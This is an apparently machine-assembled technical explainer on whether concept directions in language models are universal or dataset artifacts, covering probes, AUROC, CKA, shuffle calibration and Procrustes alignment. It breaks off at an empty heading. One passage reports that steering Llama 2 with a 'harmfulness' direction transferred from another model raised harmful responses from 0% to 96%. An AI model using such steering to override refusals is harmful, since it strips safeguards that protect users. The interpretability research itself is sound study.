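# What evidence would show that a concept representation is universal rather than a dataset artifact

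## What it means for a concept representation to be universal

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers, called concept representations, vary with concepts that people recognise, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers find these patterns by collecting labelled examples and looking for what separates one label from the other in the numbers. Many then call the representation universal, meaning that the same pattern stands for the concept in other data, languages or models.

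The pattern may instead be an artifact of the data. Suppose a developer builds a detector of false statements from English trivia and wants to run it on medical advice, on Chinese text or on next year's model. The detector may work there if it responds to falsehood, but it will fail, perhaps without anyone noticing, if it responds to some habit of the people who wrote the trivia. Either kind of detector can score well on a second dataset.

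### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation and written h below. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, h has 3,584 entries.

Truth is a useful running example because researchers disagree about whether models represent it in one way or in many. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write simple, unambiguous statements. They then recorded the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, mostly at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. In the two larger models, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate clouds. A direction is a vector in the same space as h, and a model represents truth linearly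 if some direction leads from the false cloud to the true one.

The simplest way to find a candidate direction is to subtract the class means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation over true statements and μ⁻ is the average over false ones. For example, if activations had two entries instead of thousands, with μ⁺ = (3, 1) and μ⁻ = (1, 1), then θ would be (2, 0). A statement with activation h scores θ·h and counts as true if it scores above 4, the score of the midpoint between the means. A new statement with activation (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so it counts as true.

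A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the entries of an activation h with a threshold. Besides the difference of means, the other common way to fit one is logistic regression, which chooses the weights θ and an offset b that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(θ·h + b))), usually with a penalty on large weights. Here y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The two methods can return different directions from the same data. If another feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference, whereas the difference of means stays closer to the truth direction.

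The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 5 and 3 and two false ones score 4 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means the probe still separates the classes, but with the sign reversed. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a monitor can keep a high AUROC in a new setting and still raise alarms at the wrong times.

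### Three axes and four claims

"The same in other settings" can mean the same across datasets, languages or models. A representation holds across datasets when, for example, a probe fitted on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. It can hold across languages either inside one multilingual model or between models that each learned a single language. Researchers are still investigating the second kind of cross-lingual agreement. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares separately trained English, French and Chinese models and reports partly shared representations, closer between English and French than between either and Chinese. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) addresses the same question. Evidence that a representation holds in one of these ways is little evidence that it holds in the others. Marks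 and Tegmark, for example, varied topic and sentence structure widely but studied a single model family.

Along any axis, a claim of universality can also be stronger or weaker. Four versions recur in the literature:

- *Decodability*: in every setting, some probe fitted in that setting predicts the concept.
- *Fixed readout*: one probe, fitted once and left unchanged, predicts the concept in all of them.
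- *Matched relations*: the inputs stand in the same relations to one another in each setting, so that a map of a kind chosen in advance, such as a rotation, carries one set of activations onto the other.
- *Matched effect*: the representation, once carried across by that map, changes behaviour in the new setting as it did in the old one.

The kind of map has to be chosen before testing, because a flexible enough map makes the claim of universality meaningless. With fewer inputs than activation entries, an unrestricted linear map can usually fit any target exactly. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 entries, so a probe built for Qwen's 3,584-entry activations needs a map to run on them. A fixed readout between models therefore means the old probe plus a map fitted without truth labels from the new model.

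A concept can often be decoded within each dataset even when no single probe works across all of them. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic-regression probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes worked on the task they were trained on and transferred among the three factual-recall tasks, but probes from other tasks mostly did badly on biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Marks and Tegmark found a starker case in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements separated true from false along opposite directions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would count that flip as a failure of uniformity, their requirement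 that one decoding scheme work in every domain.

A common direction may still exist when two probes fail to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes fitted on ordinary kinds of truth barely beat chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe fitted on all the domains together did well on every one. This result supports the fixed readout for the domains in the mixture, but gives less assurance about a domain outside it.

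A fixed readout can work even when the relations between inputs differ. Suppose that in English the true statements A and B have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the false statements C and D have (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). In French, A and B keep the same activations, but C and D swap theirs. The rule "first entry above zero" still separates true from false perfectly in both languages, because it doesn't depend on the second entry. But no linear map, even with a shift added, takes every statement's English activation to its French one. Such a map would keep equal steps equal, and the steps from A to B and from C to D are equal in English but point in opposite directions in French.

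The relations among activations can be identical in two models even when a concept representation affects the models' outputs differently. Suppose we copy a model and delete every connection through which the copy's later layers use the truth direction. At the layer where the direction was found, the two models still have identical activations for any given text, so every similarity score is perfect. But steering, which means adding the truth direction to an activation, changes only the original model's answers.

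In real models, a direction's accuracy as a classifier is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. When Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions, domain-specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would lower its score on a purely factual test. Marks and Tegmark fitted two probes on statements about cities, and both classified Spanish translations about equally well. They then used each probe's direction to make a 13-billion-parameter model treat false translations as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full conversion. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression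 direction scored 0.13.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) gives the clearest example of a claim that a concept direction transferred from another model has the same effect as a model's own. Huang, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' activations and used it to transfer a "harmfulness" direction. Steering Llama 2 with the transferred direction raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 96%, the same as steering it with its own direction.

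The four versions are ordered by how much has to match, but they do not strictly entail one another. For example, a reflection could map the "larger than" statements onto the "smaller than" ones even though the unchanged probe labels the second set backwards. A paper that establishes one version therefore needs a separate argument for the next.

### Why universality might be expected

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most general argument for expecting shared representations. It argues that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. It proposes three pressures toward convergence. First, fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so general-purpose training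 narrows the options. Second, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks favour them more strongly.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every photograph, caption or other observation corresponds one-to-one to an underlying event. Learners of a certain type then arrive at the same inner products between events, fixed by how often the events occur together compared with chance. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave things out. Their agreement score between vision and language models rises with capability but reaches only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot. Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that mainly the agreement about which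 inputs are near neighbours survives correction for model size.

The hypothesis concerns the overall arrangement of inputs, so even if it is right, a particular concept could still be peculiar to one model. Convergence also wouldn't show what the models had converged on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the inference that they reflect an underlying reality, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation.

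### Two kinds of dataset artifact

A *probing-data artifact* is a pattern that looks like the concept only because of how someone wrote, labelled or selected the examples used to find it. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested another team's truth probes, which had scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a collection with no negated sentences. When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Negations are easy to add, but Herrmann and Levinstein point to a harder problem. A usable dataset needs settled facts, and on settled facts "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". Similarity scores have a similar problem because a representation depends on the input data as well as on the model, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes.

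A *training-corpus artifact* is a pattern that several models share because they learned from overlapping text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a representation of truth could arise this way. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. Distinguishing the two kinds of passage helps a model predict the next words, and the paper's one-layer model learned to separate true from false statements along a line. This direction does track truth in that data, but it arose because true and false statements cluster there, and a model trained on text without that clustering might have no such direction.

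Finding the same concept representation in a second model is weak evidence that it is universal, because the two models may share training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web. If one model learned a pattern from that data, a second probably did too, and finding it in a tenth model trained on the same scrape adds almost no evidence. Li and colleagues tested the effect of overlap by training pairs of small models on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. Similarity between the models generally rose with the overlap, including on test data unlike anything in training. It also rose when the data stayed fixed and only the tasks became more alike, so shared data is not the only cause. The size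 of the effect in commercial models, which are far larger, is unknown.

### How much a result should count

Universality and a dataset artifact often predict the same observation, so a result supports universality only to the extent that the artifact explanation predicted a different one. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the representation is universal by its probability if the pattern is an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a school that treats such ratios as the proper measure of support. Mayo (2025), a philosopher of statistics from a different school, similarly argues that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the test would probably have shown it to be false if it were.

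Suppose a truth probe works on a second dataset that shares the first one's style of wording. If this success had probability 0.9 under universality and 0.8 under the artifact explanation, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and someone who began at even odds should now put universality at 53%. Now suppose the experimenter rewrites the second dataset so that the wording no longer gives the label away, and the probe still works. If the probability of success is still 0.9 under universality but only 0.1 under the artifact explanation, the ratio is 9, which would move someone from even odds to 90%. Reaching 90% with results of the first kind would take about nineteen independent successes. A believer in the Platonic hypothesis may start from better than even odds, but the ratio stays the same.

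The control also makes a failed transfer more informative. Failure shifts the odds against universality by a factor of 2 (0.2/0.1) without the control and by a factor of 9 with it. The factor of 9 assumes that a genuine truth probe still has a 0.9 chance of transferring to the rewritten dataset. If the dataset is so odd that a genuine probe would usually fail on it too, the experimenter learns very little from the test.

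Marks and Tegmark's data give an example of such a control. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect plausible text. Truth correlates with the probability that a LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text at 0.85 in the city statements and 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so a plausibility probe would transfer from one to the other about as well as a truth probe. In negated translations ("The Spanish word … does not mean …") the correlation is −0.89, so a plausibility probe should label them backwards. When Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on plausible and implausible text, those probes did fall below chance on datasets of this kind. Success on the negated statements is therefore much better evidence than success on the Spanish translations that a probe detects truth rather than plausibility. It does not rule out a training-corpus artifact, because a truth direction learned from the habits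 of web text would pass the same test in every model trained on that text.

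## Centered kernel alignment and other whole-space similarity scores

Researchers can test the claim of matched relations without choosing a concept first, by running the same inputs through two models and checking whether both sets of activations arrange those inputs in the same way. The most common score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and papers often cite a high value as evidence that two models represent the world alike.

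### How CKA works

Suppose n statements pass through both models. Stack the first model's activations into a matrix X, with one row per statement and one column per activation entry, and build Y from the second model in the same way. Then subtract each column's mean from it, so that every column averages zero. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant that cancels, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every entry of one model's activation and every entry of the other's.

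‖XᵀY‖² is also the sum, over all pairs of statements, of the dot product of their activations in the first model times the dot product of their activations in the second. CKA is therefore high when statements that lie in similar directions from the average in one model also do so in the other. CKA doesn't match individual activation entries between the models, so they can have different widths.

Rotating or reflecting either set of activations leaves CKA unchanged, as does multiplying a set by a constant or adding the same vector to every activation in it. But stretching one axis more than another changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map can't distinguish between any two full-rank representations that are at least as wide as the number of inputs. They also argued that the relative size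 of the axes carries information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the axes along which activations vary most). In their tests, CKA correctly matched corresponding layers across such networks, where older scores had failed.

### A high score without a shared concept

The sensitivity to size is a drawback because it lets high-variance axes dominate the score. Each axis that two models share contributes the product of its variances in the two models.

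Suppose two models each represent a statement's topic along an axis of variance 10 and have one other axis of variance 1. The smaller axis represents truth in the first model and something unrelated in the second, such as whether the statement mentions a person. If topic, truth and the mention of a person are all uncorrelated, the covariance between the models is 10 on the topic axis and 0 elsewhere, so the numerator of CKA is 10² = 100. Each norm in the denominator is √(10² + 1²) = √101. CKA is therefore 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the second model doesn't represent truth.

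If the second model did represent truth on its small axis, CKA would rise from 0.99 to 1, so a researcher would have to tell whether the concept is present from a difference of 0.01. A researcher could just as easily make the opposite error and miss a shared concept, because two models that share the truth axis but have unrelated large axes score 1/101, or about 0.01.

The example puts 91% of the variance on one axis, which is extreme but plausible. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, need only one or two principal components to account for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without such activations need hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at single activation entries instead of principal components and found milder concentration, with the five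 largest entries holding about 19% of the variance on average and 31% at most. How much variance an axis holds also depends on the inputs. Marks and Tegmark's statements differ in little besides topic and truth, so truth may be one of the larger axes on their data and a tiny one on ordinary web text.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a layer they could delete before CKA changed noticeably. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the intact layer. Their baseline was the difference in CKA between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They had to delete 97% of the components to exceed that baseline, and by then the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.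 Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation, exceeded the difference between seeds at about 85% of the components, when the probe was still at 70%.

CKA can also change a great deal while a model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if two identical models have axes of variance 10 and 1, and one gains a third, uncorrelated axis of variance 100 that no later layer uses, then by the arithmetic above, CKA between them falls from 1 to about 0.1. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed that in many cases they could easily manipulate the score without substantially changing what the model does. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they could even modify several layers to reach CKA values fixed in advance.

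In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised networks for similarity to a reference network so that they would learn to solve the task differently. CKA would have been a poor penalty because a network could push it arbitrarily close to 0 by keeping the reference solution in one part of its activity and filling the rest with irrelevant fluctuation. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence against a shared concept, for the same reason that a high CKA is weak evidence for one.

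### Width and depth inflate the score

Even two models with nothing in common can get a high CKA if their activations have many entries and the researcher uses few inputs. For example, if X and Y are filled with independent standard Gaussian numbers, with n rows for the inputs and d columns for the activation entries, their CKA is high when d is much larger than n.

Every entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of independent numbers. It averages zero, but its square averages n. There are d² such entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, which contributes dn² to the squared norm, and the roughly d² remaining entries contribute about n each. That makes ‖XᵀX‖² about dn² + nd², or nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y. Dividing gives

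CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

Two sets of unrelated noise get a similarity score of 0.5 when there are as many inputs as entries in each activation vector. With 1,000 inputs, the score is 0.78 for noise as wide as Qwen 2.5 7B's activations (3,584 entries) and 0.89 for noise as wide as Llama 3.3 70B's (8,192 entries). Lowering the score to 0.05 at Qwen's width would take about 68,000 inputs.

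Real activations are less spread out than this noise, so their chance level is usually lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average CKA under random pairing as √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P is the participation ratio. This ratio is the squared sum of the variances along the principal components divided by the sum of their squares, and it acts as an effective number of dimensions. For the two-axis models above, P is 11²/101, or about 1.2, so the chance level with 1,000 inputs is only about 0.001. Correcting for chance would therefore barely change their misleading score of 0.99. The more concentrated a model's variance is, the less chance similarity affects the score and the more large axes do.

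Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how misleading ordinary CKA can be. They compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. Then they shuffled the recordings, so that the network's activation for one image was paired with a person's response to another. For magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was as high after the shuffle as before.

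Much of the chance score comes from each input's dot product with itself, which is positive in any model, however the experimenter pairs the inputs. Debiased CKA removes the contribution of these self-products, and its average under random pairing is exactly zero, although individual scores can fall as low as −1. In the brain study, it was near zero for shuffled data and random numbers, and slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans.

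The number of layers also inflates similarity scores. Researchers seldom know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so many compare every pair of layers and report the best match. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs. If unrelated layers scored 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 768 independent comparisons would score about 0.36. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but more layers still make a high score by chance more likely. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so both width and depth raise the scores of larger models even when their representations are unrelated.

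### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct both kinds of inflation at once by measuring what the whole procedure yields when the pairing between inputs is meaningless. Their method works for any similarity score:

1. Decide which number to report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, and compute it on correctly matched inputs. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one of the models, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recompute that number from scratch, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeat this many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations.
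3. Pool the shuffled scores with s and sort them. The threshold τ is the value at the 95th percentile, which with 200 shuffles is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 into 0.20 and leaves a perfect score at 1. If the two models are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. The search for the best layers has to be repeated in every shuffle, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, scores for pure noise still rose with depth.

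The guarantee assumes that, if the models were unrelated, every shuffle would be as likely as the real order. This assumption fails when the inputs come in clusters. For example, a set of true and false statements built from templates may contain dozens about the same country. An experimenter using such data needs shuffles that preserve the grouping.

Gröger and colleagues then used the data behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, for 204 pairs in all. The ratio of activation dimensions to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so some pairs were well within the range where noise produces high similarity scores.

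They also used neighbour overlap, the score Huh and colleagues had relied on. For each input, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each model, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs. With n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of the models' widths.

Gröger and colleagues measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which inputs are close to one another, but not in the exact distances. A version of CKA that emphasises close pairs showed no agreement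 after calibration.

These correlations describe a trend across models, not how similar any two models are. Calibrated CKA can be well above zero for every pair and still not rise with capability. The retest therefore weakens the argument that better models are converging on one representation, but it does not establish how much any two models already share.

### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1% of the data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that when models agree on neighbours at this scale, it only shows that they sort inputs into the same broad categories. In a small collection, a given car may have the same nearest neighbour in a vision model and a language model because the collection contains no closer match. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car photographed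 in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model can be a caption that names the same make.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 queries but enlarged the pool in which they searched for each query's nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 in the original pool to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the pool instead of a fixed number of neighbours. In a pool of one million, the tendency of stronger language models to align better with vision models disappeared with ten neighbours but returned with the nearest 1%.

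The overlap doesn't collapse between models of the same kind. Two OpenLLaMA language models of different sizes, or two vision models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large pools. Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast on smaller collections of photographs. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it barely changed between copies of the small language model Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. They attribute at least part of the drop to the finer scale of the comparison, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set.

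The stable overlap is the more relevant result for a claim about truth or harmfulness in language models, and it is encouraging. But copies of one model share their training data, so an artifact of that data would produce the same overlap.

Koepke and colleagues also found the large-axis problem in real data. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the rank correlation of all pairwise distances. Three axes accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, and the vision and language models agreed well on those three. They disagreed on the many smaller axes, which hardly affected CKA. Two vision models ordered these smaller axes consistently, as did two language models, so the axes were not noise.

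### Whether overall geometry converges

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways. It uses all inputs rather than only nearby ones, and it depends on how far apart inputs are, not just on which ones are near. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that either difference could explain why one measure's trend survived calibration and the other's did not.

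To compare models across the whole dataset without comparing distances, You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. They counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap was significant in all 204 model pairs and generally rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. When a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's weight to about 0.4, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap kept 35%. When a 1% mismatch had the same effect, both kept about 6%, and the trend with capability flattened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, near and far, and much less on the distances between them.

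Shi and colleagues question the claim about far inputs. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly measures neighbour overlap. In the vision and language models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links, which connect one local group to another, overlapped more than chance would predict, but the study did not establish a trend with model size.

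Shi and colleagues confirmed that the difference in distances is real. One model's distances could be a stretched copy of the other's, which would lower CKA without changing any point's neighbours. To test this, they fitted the best straight line relating the two models' squared distances, then allowed any order-preserving curve. For the typical pair, the curve explained about a thousandth or less of the mismatch beyond what the line explained. The models therefore differ in which distances are larger, as well as in the scale of those distances.

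Their main objection is to the calibration itself. The threshold τ comes from the pair of layers that scores highest under shuffling, which tends to be the pair with the highest effective dimension and may not be the pair with the best real match. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.25, so the larger model ranks lower despite its better raw match.

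Shi and colleagues tested for this effect within four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size. When they used the maximum CKA across layers, calibration changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they used a layer chosen in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correlation kept its sign after calibration in every family. Calibration hardly changed the trend in debiased CKA in any family.

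It is too early to say that this confirms the original hypothesis, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each activation to unit length. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at mid depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after the chance level was subtracted. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Because this routine preprocessing step can reverse the trends, they can't yet be attributed to the models themselves. It remains unclear whether overall geometry converges as capability increases, and the neighbour trend that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration is less secure than it first appeared.

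Some evidence suggests that the trend has levelled off. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models, including much more recent ones. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with vision models did not keep rising as the older models' results had suggested it would. The rise partly continued on benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

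### Whether similarity on one dataset holds on another

A similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the two models being compared, so a claim of universality also needs the score to stay consistent when the inputs change. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between each pair of datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets.

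If one pair of models is more alike than another on one dataset, it probably is on the next one too, though the scores themselves varied from dataset to dataset. Some datasets, notably medical images and photographs of aircraft, gave rankings that agreed poorly with almost all the others. How a model was trained affected the consistency of its similarities more than its size or architecture did. Models trained without labels had the most consistent similarities, and comparisons between models trained on labelled images and models trained on image-text pairs were the least consistent.

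Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models with similar representations have similar accuracy. On narrow datasets, such as one of flowers, pairs with high CKA had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

The evidence is thinner for language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs of language models on general text, two sets of mathematics problems and questions that test truthfulness. Scores on general text ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest score, although models from the same family usually scored higher together than models from different families. A large axis present in only one of the two models would be enough to produce such a low score. Scores on general text agreed relatively poorly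 with scores on grade-school mathematics.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compared text models on successive groups of 500 English words, ordered from most to least common, and found that the models agreed less on rarer words. The decline was close to linear in one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how estimation error shrinks with more examples. This suggests that models agree less about rare words because each has learned them from less text. Safety monitors often look for things that are rare in training data, so a similarity score computed on ordinary text may well overstate how similarly two models represent those things.

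Some researchers therefore rely less on the score. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses CKA only to compare layers with one another, repeats the comparison with equal numbers of inputs, and reports a second measure alongside CKA.

### What a calibrated score rules out

Shuffling destroys every relationship between two models' activations, including those due to surface features. Suppose two models represent only the number of words in a statement. Each arranges the statements along a single line by length, so their CKA is 1. The average score after shuffling 1,000 statements is 0.001, and the calibrated score is still 1. The calibration correctly rejects the hypothesis that the models are unrelated. It can't reject the hypothesis that a surface feature accounts for the whole relationship, because shuffling destroys a relationship based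 on length just as it would destroy one based on a shared concept.

Testing the second hypothesis requires changing the inputs. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same abstract rules in two vocabularies with no words in common and computes CKA between a model's activations for the two versions. A high score can't come from shared words, though it could still come from a shared sentence pattern. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) keeps the words of captions but scrambles their order, which damages the meaning. Scrambling lowered CKA between language and vision models, so vocabulary and length can't account for all of the original agreement. Gröger and colleagues mention a statistical alternative by Cui and colleagues, who use regression to remove the similarity of the inputs before comparing the models. This corrects only for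 surface features that someone has measured.

A high calibrated CKA on ordinary data is about as probable if two models share only topic and style as it is if they also share a representation of truth, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however small the p-value. Controlled inputs can raise the ratio for the claim that the models share something beyond surface form, but they don't identify what that is. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA "does not by itself identify which specific features are shared". To find out whether truth is among them, a researcher has to take the truth direction from one model, map it into the other, and test whether it still separates true statements from false ones.

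## Procrustes alignment between separately trained models

Because training starts from random weights, two separately trained models can store the same information along different axes, even if they share an architecture. A direction from one therefore means little in the other without a map between them. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that a model's coordinates depend on accidents such as its starting weights, while the angles between related concepts reflect the data and the task. If he is right, a rotation should mostly align one model's activations with the other's, and Procrustes alignment finds the best such rotation.

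### Finding the best rotation

The method needs anchor pairs, which are matched inputs to the two models. Two English models can read the same sentences, while an English and a French model can read a sentence and its translation. Let X and Y be the two models' centred activation matrices, as for CKA, with one row for each of the n anchor pairs. If both have d columns, Procrustes alignment looks for the d × d matrix W that minimises

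‖XW − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

The constraint restricts W to rotations and reflections. These leave lengths unchanged, so ‖XW‖ = ‖X‖, and the squared error expands to

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on that are never negative. The trace then equals the sum of each σ times the matching diagonal entry of VᵀWᵀU. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when the matrix is the identity. Solving for W gives

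W = UVᵀ

For example, suppose four statements have activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in another. XᵀY then has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), so W = UVᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W maps (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and it matches all four statements exactly. If (0, 1) is the truth direction in the first model, the researcher should test (−1, 0) in the second. When the models have different widths, the same formula rotates the directions it can match and drops the rest.

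The smallest possible error depends on the sum of the σ values, whereas the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, so large axes dominate Procrustes alignment less than they dominate CKA. In the earlier example of two models that share only a topic axis of variance 10, CKA was 0.99. The Procrustes score, the sum of the σ values divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖, is 10/11, or 0.91. This fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that deleting small components from BERT changes Procrustes distance sooner than it changes CKA.

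### Rotations and free linear maps

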